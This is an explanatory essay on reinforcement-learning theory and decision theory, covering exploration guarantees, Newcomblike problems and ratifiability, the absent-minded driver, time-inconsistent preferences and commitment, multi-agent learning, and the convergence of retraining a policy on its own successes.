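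The proof works because exploration makes the agent sometimes depart from its usual path, so forecasts of its actual future must account for those departures. Suppose there are two actions and the agent explores 10% of the time. It then takes any given action with a probability of at least 5%, and any given sequence of three actions with a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. If its forecasts stayed wrong about what follows one of those sequences, its forecasts of its actual future would stay wrong too, by at least 1/8,000 as much. The errors in its forecasts of its actual future go to zero, so the errors about what follows each sequence must as well. Discounting makes sufficiently long sequences negligible.

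Kim and Lee use the same method for a new agent, *AIQI*, which doesn't model its environment. It directly forecasts its own future return after each action and usually takes the action with the highest forecast. It also comes close to optimal under a grain of truth condition, but the theorem requires it to explore very rarely. To get within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99, AIQI can explore at most once in 10,000 steps. With two actions, the guaranteed chance of a particular three-step departure is only about 1 in 8 trillion. The theorem's guarantee holds in the long run, which could take a very long time to reach.

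The guarantee also depends on AIQI learning from its own behavior. If it learns from a record of another agent's behavior, it may end up maximizing the value of taking one action and then behaving like that agent, much as goal-conditioned agents do.

Exploration is most dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting certain strict standards of long-run optimality are sure to die eventually, because they keep trying things that might be fatal. Kim and Lee's standard compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position. A runner that has explored its way into an inescapable chasm therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

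## Agents that are predicted, that forget, or whose preferences change

In most of the cases so far, a consistent agent missed the best return because it never entered some state or because some of its estimates were wrong. Even an agent that has tried everything and whose estimates are all right can fall short if others act on predictions of its behavior, if it forgets what it has done, or if its preferences change.

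### A friend who predicts where the agent will go

Suppose an agent wants to meet a friend at one of two cafés, A and B. They can't talk beforehand, but the friend knows the agent's habits. Meeting at A is worth 1, meeting at B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If the agent goes to B with probability p, the friend does too. (The friend knows the agent's policy but not which café it will pick that day.) The agent's values are therefore

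Q(A) = 1 − p

Q(B) = 2p

An agent that always goes to A meets its friend there every day and earns 1 a day. Going to B would be worth 0, since the friend would be at A, so A is the greedy choice and the agent's values are accurate. But an agent that always went to B would earn 2 a day.

More exploration doesn't fix this. If the agent tries B one day in twenty, so does the friend, and the agent correctly learns that B is worth 0.1 and A 0.95. B becomes the better choice only if the agent goes there more than a third of the time. At exactly a third, both cafés are worth 2/3, so either choice is greedy, yet this policy has the lowest return of any policy.

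The earlier proof that greedy choices in every state are optimal assumed that the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of the agent's policy. Here, changing the policy changes what the friend does. By the old values, switching from A to B loses 1. But the switch raises the value of B from 0 to 2, so the agent gains 1 overall.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, call a problem like this a *Newcomblike decision process*, which is a Markov decision process where rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its action. In one of their examples, engineers compare a careful driving style for self-driving cars with an aggressive one by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the cars are using, so they treat them the same either way, and careful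 driving may look better. But if the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut them off, and trips take longer.

Bell and colleagues borrow the term *ratifiable* from decision theory to describe policies like "always A". A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value, given that the agent follows that policy. The café example has three ratifiable policies: "always A", "always B", and going to B a third of the time. In any symmetric game against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

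### Newcomb's problem

The best policy is one of the ratifiable ones in the café example, but not in *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick described in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

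In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy. An agent that takes one box with probability p finds the opaque box full with probability p, so

Q(one box) = 1,000,000p

Q(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. The only ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both, which earns $1,000. Always taking one box earns $1,000,000, but it isn't ratifiable, so it is inconsistent by this standard.

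In other problems, the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects the man to choose. Suppose survival is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man favors one city, the other is better, so the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. This gives him 5 on average, the most he can get.

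### What a learning agent can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that standard value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. These agents estimate a Q-value for each action, and over time they almost always choose an action with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates approach the true values for that policy. If the policy used an inferior action, that action's estimate would eventually fall below another's, and the agent would abandon the policy. The policy must therefore be ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting.

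Common algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA learn accurate estimates in this setting if they keep a separate value for every state and action, explore forever, and use suitable learning rates, and if outcomes vary continuously with the policy. An agent like this can't learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It tries both options many times, but the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever option it picks on a given try, so it correctly learns that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

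If the agent stops exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The theorem then requires only that those actions have equal values. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that explores too little can therefore stay on the best policy here, unlike the unlucky runner, who missed the ridge for lack of exploration.

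Even the weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the reward for one action is always 1 higher than for the other, but both rewards fall by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of taking the better action. The best policy takes the better action 50.5% of the time. This policy mixes two actions with unequal values, so no agent of this kind can settle on it.

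When outcomes vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. Suppose an agent in Death in Damascus takes its top-rated action except for rare random exploration. Death always knows which city the agent currently favors, so the agent's average reward falls toward 0 as it explores less, while choosing by coin toss would average 5. In a variant where the best policy is to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time, softmax agents reliably learned that policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never settle.

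An agent whose policy never settles may still take each action a steady fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues prove that, in problems with a single state, if the agent's exploration fades to zero, all the actions it takes a positive fraction of the time must give the same reward when the agent always takes them. In the café example, "always A" earns a reward of 1 and "always B" earns 2, so such an agent can't keep dividing its days between them in fixed proportions. In some problems, even the fractions don't seem to settle. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. The move the agents chose most often kept changing, at longer and longer intervals.

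### Causal and evidential replies

Philosophers disagree about whether this result counts against one-boxing or against ratifiability as a test.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both gets $1,000 more either way. On this view, the Q-values above correctly measure what the agent's choice can cause. One-boxers get richer because the predictor rewards a policy, and by the time the agent chooses, it is too late to earn that reward.

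A causal decision theorist might still agree to become a one-boxer before the prediction. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that this depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would still prefer to take both boxes at any later time.

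An evidential decision theorist takes one box. Taking it is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw that choice, so the agent should expect about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 for taking both. If we calculate Q-values this way, one-boxing is the greedy action and the conflict disappears.

The usual objection is that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The model that learned from an expert to expect a prize in whichever box it opened made this kind of mistake, because the link between choice and prize no longer held when the model chose for itself. In Newcomb's problem, the link still holds when the agent chooses for itself, so the evidential argument is much harder to dismiss.

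The outcome also depends on whether the predictor forecasts the policy or the act. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, which an ordinary MDP can represent. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000. An ordinary Q-learner would then learn to take one box.

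There is even a causal argument for one-boxing. The predictor may have made its forecast by simulating the agent, and the agent may be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possibility. If it is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If it isn't, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

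Cooper and colleagues extend this argument to predictors that respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the response is a differentiable function of the policy, they can assign the agent beliefs about where it is so that the best policy is consistent with causal reasoning, though worse policies may be consistent with it too. The approach can fail if a tiny change in the policy makes the predictor's response jump.

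### Comparing whole policies

An agent can avoid the conflict by comparing policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents that can't assign a sensible probability to every possibility. Their agent keeps a set of possible models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value across them.

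In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy α, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a random guess. An agent that takes one box with probability p has an expected return of

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The bracket is the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing, and the last term is the dollar the agent gets when it takes both boxes. The return rises with p if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent correctly took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policy in the café game and the uneven version of Death in Damascus.

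However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and the worst-case rule had no effect. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would have taken one box. The result shows that comparing policies works when the agent knows how the environment responds to them, but learning that response is the harder problem. Comparing policies also takes much more computation in longer tasks, since twenty two-way choices already allow about a million deterministic policies.

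### Several learners

When several agents learn together, each one's environment includes the others' policies. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied which combinations of policies such learners can settle on. They take one deterministic policy per agent and calculate each agent's Q-values assuming everyone follows these policies. If each agent's chosen action is strictly the best by these Q-values in every situation, the combination is stable, meaning that learners that start close enough converge to it. They prove this for Q-learning with random exploration and for actor-critic methods.

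A stable combination can be bad for everyone. In the *donation game*, each of two players can give up 1 so that the other gets 2. If both give, each gains 1. But a player always keeps 1 more by not giving, so in a single round the only stable combination is for neither to give, and both get nothing. Learners who explore little and start out optimistic can end up giving most of the time, but only because their value estimates are biased. In the *Stag Hunt*, both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

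Repeating the donation game can make giving consistent. Suppose a gift now costs the giver 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, and both players follow a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". They give if both made the same choice in the last round, and refuse otherwise. A player who refuses once gets 5 instead of 4, then 0 instead of 4 in the next round, when both refuse. After that, both go back to giving. Refusing gains 1 now and loses 4 one round later, so it lowers the player's discounted return if the discount factor is above 1/4.

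Never giving is also stable in the repeated game, so caring about the future doesn't eliminate the bad outcome. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, the agents started out refusing but learned to give. Each update used a limited sample of rounds, and the resulting noise helped them escape the bad outcome. In the Stag Hunt, smaller samples made the updates noisier and the escape faster.

### Forgetting

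An agent with a poor memory can face the same problem on its own. Suppose a man hides a spare key every morning and needs it every evening, but by then he has forgotten where he put it. He can use the shed (A) or the porch (B). Finding the key in the shed is worth 1, finding it on the porch is worth 2 because it is closer, and looking in the wrong place is worth 0.

If he always uses the shed, he can't gain by changing only one of his habits. In the morning, he knows he will look in the shed, so hiding the key on the porch is worth 0. In the evening, he correctly believes the key is in the shed, so looking on the porch is also worth 0. He makes both choices every day and all his beliefs are true, but he gets 1 instead of the 2 he would get by always using the porch.

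If he remembered the morning, "the key is on the porch" would be a separate state in the evening, and his best choice in that state would be to look on the porch. Working backward, he would then hide the key there. Without that memory, he has to make the same evening choice wherever he hid the key, and the one-shot deviation principle no longer holds. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem with this structure to show that a strategy can be inferior even though no single-step change improves it.

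He could solve the problem by changing both habits at once, as long as he remembered the new plan in the evening. A note on the door would also work, but Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids so they can study forgetting itself. Reconsidering whole plans isn't always enough. Piccione and Rubinstein give another example in which no change to the rest of the plan looks worthwhile at any point, but the plan still isn't the best one.

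### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. His best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Wagner's task with two forks and a single value for "left" is the same problem with the payoffs divided by four, so it has the same best plan.

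Suppose he reaches an intersection. Under his plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he puts the chance that he is at the first at 3/5. If he can choose a new exit probability for this intersection and any later one, he does best by exiting with probability 2/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his goal hasn't changed. The only plan he wouldn't want to abandon is to exit with probability 5/9, but that is worth only 32/27, a ninth less than the best plan.

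Aumann, Hart and Perry dispute this reasoning. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox or inconsistency. In their view, the driver's decision at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should take his behavior at the other intersection as given. Suppose he exits a third of the time at the other one. Exiting now is then worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

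and continuing is worth

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The options tie, so he has no reason to change his plan.

| Probability of exiting | Expected payoff | Consistent if he controls this and any later intersection | Consistent if he controls only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | no | yes |
| 5/9 | 1.19 | yes | no |

The test in the last column is Piccione and Rubinstein's weaker condition for an agent's successive selves. Every optimal strategy meets it, but inferior strategies can too, as Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out. For example, if the man with the key couldn't tell morning from evening, he would need one policy for both, and his values would be the same as in the café example. The inferior policy of always using the shed would then pass the test. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recalculate the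 best plan at each intersection and follow it.

In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein say that neither assumption about control is obviously right. A driver who changes his mind at one intersection may have no reason to think he would act differently in identical circumstances at the next. This resembles the dispute over Newcomb's problem, which also concerns whether one choice is evidence about another made for the same reasons. The simulation argument makes the resemblance closer, since an agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation is in much the same position as the driver.

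Part of the puzzle is that the driver's expectations change without any news. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show that this can be harmless. A passenger rides in a car that has a 1/2 chance of exiting at each of two identical intersections. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, but at an intersection the passenger should put it at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an intersection. These assessments are consistent because a passenger who buys at every intersection buys two tickets on every winning trip but only one on some losing trips. This policy makes $5 per trip on average.

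### Preferences that change

The driver wants the same thing all evening. Now suppose a woman has to do a task within three days. Its unpleasantness is 4 if she does it on day 1, 5 on day 2 and 7 on day 3. On any given day, she counts that day's unpleasantness in full and all future unpleasantness at half. The table shows how unpleasant each option seems to her at different times.

| When she considers it | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Favorite |
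|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | day 1 |
| Day 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | day 2 |
| Day 2 | – | 5 | 3.5 | day 3 |

On day 2, she would put the task off, since 3.5 is less than 5. She knows this on day 1, so she compares 4 for doing the task now with 3.5 for doing it on day 3, and she waits. She does the task on day 3, at a cost of 7. She predicts her own behavior correctly throughout, and each choice is the best by her standards at the time.

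Whether she has done badly depends on which standard we use. The day before, she would have chosen day 1, which also has the lowest full cost. On day 1, she would rather wait until day 3 than start, but she would most like to wait until day 2 and can't count on herself to act then. Unlike the runner, she has no single return that she tries to maximize in every decision.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analyzed this kind of conflict for a person deciding how to spread consumption over time. The plan that looks best today is generally one the person won't follow later. Someone who doesn't realize this keeps making plans and breaking them. Someone who does can either *precommit*, by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them, or treat their future disobedience as a constraint and choose the best plan they will actually carry out. The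 second strategy is consistent planning, and the woman with the task does it perfectly.

Strotz shows that the conflict disappears if the person discounts the future at a constant rate, because the relative importance of two future dates then stays the same as they approach. If the woman halved costs again for each further day of delay, then on the day before, the discounted costs of the three options would be 2, 1.25 and 0.875. She would prefer day 3 then, and still prefer it on days 1 and 2. Her behavior would be the same as before, but it would now match the plan she preferred at the start.

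Knowing that she will procrastinate can still help her. Suppose the task costs 9 on day 3. On day 2, she would still put it off, since the discounted cost of waiting is 4.5, which is less than 5. If she foresees this on day 1, she compares 4 now with 4.5 for day 3 and does the task at once. If she wrongly expects to do it on day 2, she waits and ends up doing it on day 3 at a cost of 9. With the original costs, foreseeing the delay doesn't help her, because on day 1 even waiting until day 3 looks better than starting.

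### Consistent and optimal government policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) distinguishes consistent from optimal economic policy. Under a consistent policy, the government makes the best choice at each point, given what has already happened and that it will choose the same way later. Kydland and Prescott show that such a policy may not be optimal, even if the government has a fixed goal and knows the effects of its actions.

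In one of their examples, houses on a flood plain would be worth 2 to their owners if a dam protected them, but would suffer 10 in flood damage without one. The dam costs the public 5. Once the houses exist, the government does better to build the dam, because it prevents 10 in damage. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the overall result is 2 − 5 = −3. If the government could convince people that it would never build the dam, nobody would build there, and the result would be 0.

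The government and the woman with the task both need a way to bind themselves, but for different reasons. The government's preferences stay the same, and its problem is that people predict its policy, as in Newcomb's problem. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* how surprising it was that this problem could arise even in a society of identical households.

In the mountain race, a bad choice in a state the agent never visited kept it from a better return, but here such a choice helps. Refusing to build the dam would be a mistake if the houses existed, but if people believe the government will refuse, they won't build them. Checking only the visited states would accept this policy, while checking every state would reject it in favor of the policy that leads to a loss of 3.

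### Binding oneself in advance

In all these cases, the agent could do better by committing to its later choice in advance. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that would otherwise take both boxes could pay up to $999,000 before the prediction to become a reliable one-boxer without ending up worse off. A government can pass a law against building the dam. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains that policymakers can sometimes improve outcomes by limiting their own discretion.

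For the woman with the task, a small penalty is enough. The day before, she could agree to pay a friend 0.6 on the evening of day 1 if she hasn't done the task by then. On day 1, she compares 4 for doing it with 0.6 + 3.5 = 4.1 for waiting, so she does it. This works even if nobody else knows about the agreement, as long as the friend will collect. When the benefit comes from being predicted, the commitment also has to affect the prediction, so a secret law against the dam wouldn't keep anyone from building on the flood plain.

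Commitment also has drawbacks. It gives the earlier self's preferences priority, and the woman on day 1 could reasonably ask why yesterday's view of the costs should count for more than today's. It also prevents her from responding to new information. If she had bound herself absolutely to doing the task on day 1 and then woke up ill, she would have to do it at a cost of 8, even though the cost would be only 5 the next day. The penalty is more flexible, because she could accept the loss of 0.6 and wait.

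## Retraining a policy on its own actions

Commitment helps an agent that expects to choose badly later. Goal-conditioned agents have the opposite problem, because they choose well later but plan as if they would behave like the agents in their training records. An obvious remedy is to let the agent act for a while, record its runs, and condition on success again using the new records. Its forecast of its later choices is then based on its own behavior.

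### What each round does

Each round multiplies the probability of every action by the chance of success after taking it if the previous round's policy makes the later choices. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent in the mountain race starts by tossing a coin at every fork. In the first round, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest three times in four, so the odds of ridge to forest go from 1:1 to 2:3. The same round eliminates "down" on the ridge. From then on the ridge always succeeds, and its odds grow by a third in every round. After k rounds (k ≥ 1),

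P(ridge) = 1 / (1 + 2 × (3/4)^k)

P(success) = 3/4 + P(ridge)/4

| Rounds | P(ridge) | P(success) | κ, softmax at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.868 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.886 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.678 | 0.920 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.975 | 0.261 |

The agent misjudges the ridge only in the first round of retraining, but it needs two more rounds to recover. In longer games, recovery takes more retraining. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game with three rounds. In a ten-round version, after one round of retraining, the agent picks the winning opening once in 257 games. It now always wins after that opening, so the odds that it picks the opening double with each further round of retraining, but they don't reach 1:1 until the ninth.

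Retraining multiplies the agent's old probabilities, so even a small advantage compounds. The procedure that builds a coherent policy instead discards the old probabilities and applies the choice rule to the agent's values. With softmax at a temperature of 1, that procedure stops when the agent takes the ridge 4/7 of the time, but a retrained agent passes 4/7 in its fourth round. In the table, κ falls as the agent approaches the policy that softmax gives at that temperature, and rises once the agent goes past it.

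### Lower temperatures and changed rewards

In a deterministic environment, Karwowski and Douglas show that two other methods lead to the same policies as retraining.

One way to get the formula above is to condition the starting policy just once, with every reward multiplied by k. Rewards here are log-probabilities, so this raises each chance of success to the power k, and a late finish counts as (3/4)^k. Multiplying the rewards by k has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k.

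The round-k policy acts as if a run had to succeed k times to count. An agent that can rehearse could get the round-ten policy without retraining. It would rehearse whole races, choosing each action by coin toss, until a run passed ten independent success checks, and then use that run. This takes 3.6 rehearsals on average. In the ten-round card game, matching 16 rounds of retraining takes about a thousand rehearsals per game. Karwowski and Douglas describe this as a trade-off between computation during training and computation during use.

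In the other method, the agent adds the logarithm of its posterior action probabilities to the original rewards after each round, then conditions the original coin toss on the new rewards. After one round in the race, the ridge's first move has a reward of log 0.4 and the forest's log 0.6, while the reward for each forest branch falls from log 3/4 to log 3/8. A coin-tosser would now succeed with probability 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 after taking the ridge and 0.6 × 3/8 = 0.225 after taking the forest. Conditioning on success gives the ridge a probability of 0.2/0.425, or 47%, as in the table.

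Karwowski and Douglas state this result for every starting policy, but their definition of folding matches retraining only if the starting policy is uniform. Suppose two actions always succeed, and the agent starts by choosing one of them two thirds of the time. Retraining leaves this policy unchanged, but folding counts the starting probabilities twice, which turns odds of 2:1 into 4:1. Conditioning a uniform policy on the changed rewards, instead of the starting policy, fixes this.

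Random outcomes break the link between retraining and lower temperatures. In Karwowski and Douglas's example, one state succeeds 1/3 of the time and another 2/3. Action *a* leads to the worse state three times in four, and action *b* leads to each state half the time, so *a* succeeds with probability 5/12 and *b* with probability 1/2. Two rounds of retraining square these averages, and the agent takes *a* with probability 25/61. Doubling the rewards squares the success rates of the two states before averaging them, which gives 7/17. (The main text gives 25/61 as the result of one round, but the appendix shows that it takes two.)

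The gap there is small, 0.410 against 0.412, but it can determine where the process ends. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of −1, which counts as a 37% chance of success, and a gamble with a 30% chance of certain success and a 70% chance of certain failure. Retraining compares 0.37 with 0.30 in every round and moves the agent toward the sure reward. If the agent multiplies the rewards by k instead, the sure reward counts as 0.37^k and the gamble still counts as 0.30. When k is 2 or more, the agent favors the gamble, which is the worse choice.

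### When retraining reaches an optimal policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state, repeated goal conditioning converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of success. At the last step, an action's probability after k rounds is proportional to its starting probability times the kth power of its success rate, so the probability of a worse action shrinks geometrically relative to that of the best one. Once the policy at the last step has nearly converged, the same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first.

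According to their proof, equally good actions also keep their starting proportions. This holds at the last step but can fail at earlier ones. If every forest finish counted as a success, the two trails would be equally good for an agent that goes up when on the ridge. But the first round would still halve the ridge's weight, and the agent would end up taking the ridge a third of the time. It would win every race, so the policy would still be optimal.

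The condition on the starting policy is essential because retraining multiplies the probability of each action, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. The underconfident agent always takes the forest, so every round returns the same policy. An agent that tosses a coin at the start but never goes up on the ridge improves only once. It never wins by the ridge, so the first round eliminates that route, and the agent then wins three races in four however long the retraining goes on.

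Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove a more general result, answering a question that Russo had left open. They show that retraining converges to the best value any policy can achieve using only actions the starting policy can take. Their proof allows random transitions and tasks with no last step, as long as the equations for each policy's values have a single, finite solution. The starting policy must also have some chance of earning a reward from every state, because the update has nothing to reweight where there is no such chance.

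Convergence can be slow. In an example from Russo, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. An agent that starts by choosing each option half the time closes 1% of the gap to the best success rate in its first round, and it needs 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time. Picking the option with the higher success rate would take one step. For discounted tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun guarantee a shortfall below ε after a number of rounds proportional to (1/ε)^p. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a starting policy whose best action is worth at least half the maximum in every state, their formula gives p ≈ 98. This is a worst-case bound, and convergence may be much faster on typical problems. In the race, the shortfall soon shrinks by about a quarter per round.

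They see this slowness as an advantage because small changes keep learning stable. The policy also stays random, so the agent keeps collecting information about every action it started with.

In theory, any nonzero starting probability is enough. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start but goes up on the ridge only once in a thousand visits. With exact calculations, it prefers the ridge after 25 rounds. But if it learns from 1,000 recorded races, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a win over the ridge. In that case, a model that copied only the recorded wins would never take the ridge again.

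The theorems also assume that the agent can make a separate choice in every state. The man who forgets where he hid his key can't, because his choice of where to look can't depend on where he hid it. Suppose he starts out choosing the shed three times in four, both when hiding the key and when looking for it. Finding it in the shed counts as half a success, and finding it on the porch counts as a full one. Repeatedly conditioning on success raises the shed's share to 82%, then 91%, and eventually toward 100%. Although every action had a nonzero probability at the start, he ends up always using the shed, which is the worse of the two consistent habits.

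### Success can rise while return falls

Karwowski and Douglas state that expected return never falls from one round to the next. Their proof tracks the probability of success. If q is the chance of success after each action, reweighting the actions by q changes their average chance of success from E[q] to E[q²]/E[q]. The change equals the variance of q divided by its mean, so it can't be negative. Working backward from the last step extends the result to the whole policy, even when outcomes are random.

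But return is defined as the expected sum of rewards, and the rewards are logarithms. For example, an agent may have to choose between a sure −1 and an even gamble on 0 or −10, where the gamble has the higher chance of success (50% against 37%). If the agent starts by picking each option half the time, its expected return is −3. After one round of retraining, it gambles 58% of the time. Its chance of success rises from 0.434 to 0.444, but its expected return falls to about −3.30, and with more rounds it approaches −5.

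In deterministic environments the statement is true as written. After k rounds, each run's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × total reward), so raising k always shifts weight toward runs with higher totals. Karwowski and Douglas tested five deterministic and five stochastic problems for five rounds each and found the expected improvement in both kinds. But so few randomly generated problems could easily include no gamble as lopsided as this one.

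Russo's remedy for random environments is to scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The chance of success then increases with the expected return. If −10 maps to 0 and 0 maps to 1, the sure option succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 50%. One round of retraining raises the expected return from −3 to −2.43. Brun and Sun extend the guarantee to rewards collected during a run.

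This remedy depends on the range of possible returns. If some other outcome could return −1,000, the two options would have success rates of 99.9% and 99.5%, and one round of retraining would hardly change the policy. Developers often use a threshold instead, counting only runs above a certain score as successes. Thresholds can speed up learning, but a high one can reward luck, just as conditioning on a top score does. Russo illustrates both effects with 100 options, one reliably good and the rest volatile. Moderately high thresholds pick out the good option faster than proportional labels do, but very high ones favor the volatile options and lower the average return.

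### Experiments in small problems

Karwowski and Douglas measured return and incoherence in their 140 random decision problems, which last three to six steps and offer two to four actions in each state. They started from a uniform policy and applied four rounds of goal conditioning. The correlation between return and coherence (the negative of κ at a temperature of 1) averaged 0.978 within a single problem and was 0.863 when they pooled all the problems. They suggest that incoherence could help monitor training.

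The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that move steadily in one direction over a few rounds will correlate strongly. The relationship also doesn't last. In longer runs at a fixed temperature, Karwowski and Douglas found that incoherence fell and then rose while return kept improving. In the race, every gain in success after the third round comes with a higher κ. So falling incoherence is a sign of progress early in training, but a later rise isn't evidence that the policy is getting worse.

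They also state that incoherence vanishes as the number of rounds goes to infinity and the temperature goes to zero. This requires the temperature to fall slowly enough. After ten rounds in the race, κ is 0.018 at a temperature of 0.1 but about 29 at 0.001, because the agent still takes the forest one time in ten and the choice rule almost never selects it.

Karwowski and Douglas also found that agents' incoherence correlates loosely with how often a random policy's values point to the wrong action in a problem (0.395), and more weakly with the problem's *effective horizon* (0.244, 95% confidence interval 0.082 to 0.394).

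Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the effective horizon to explain why reinforcement learning with neural networks works in some environments and fails in others. They found that learning tends to succeed when the actions with the highest values under a random policy are also optimal. The effective horizon is defined using an agent that tries every sequence of k moves, follows each with m random continuations, and makes the first move of the sequence with the best average return. It is the smallest value of k + log m for which this agent finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The base of the logarithm is the number of actions. In the race, searching two moves ahead is enough, because "ridge, then up" is then one of the sequences the agent tries.

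Karwowski and Douglas take the similarity as a sign that these learning algorithms behave roughly like naive goal conditioning. The evidence for this is weak, since a correlation of 0.244 accounts for only 6% of the variation. Longer problems may also score higher on both measures, because κ adds up over steps and a longer problem can need a deeper search.

In their earlier experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a small neural network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They prompted it to win and had it play against an opponent that moved at random, then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. The table shows averages over four repetitions. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the divergence measures how far the prompt to win changes the model's play.

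| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Divergence, moving first | Divergence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose after each round, even in games where the model moved second, which it never did in the retraining games. The divergence fell and then rose. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees lower incoherence only in the limit, but two rounds are too few to tell a trend from noise. Another result fits the theory more closely. After one round of retraining, the model scored 0.725 without the prompt to win, about the same as it had scored with the prompt before retraining. This is the expected result if the model had learned to imitate its own prompted play.

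The random decision problems are a good check on the mathematics because every value in them can be calculated exactly. They are much less informative about large networks, which learn from limited samples and can't adjust each state separately.

### Language models that learn from their own successes

When a language model writes an answer, it just adds each token (a word or piece of a word) to the text so far. Russo notes that this makes the environment deterministic, which removes most of the trouble with random outcomes. If a program also checks each answer and always gives the same verdict, a single exact round of success conditioning would remove every wrong answer, and further rounds would change nothing. Real training doesn't achieve this because developers can sample only some of the answers and a change to the model's parameters affects many answers at once.

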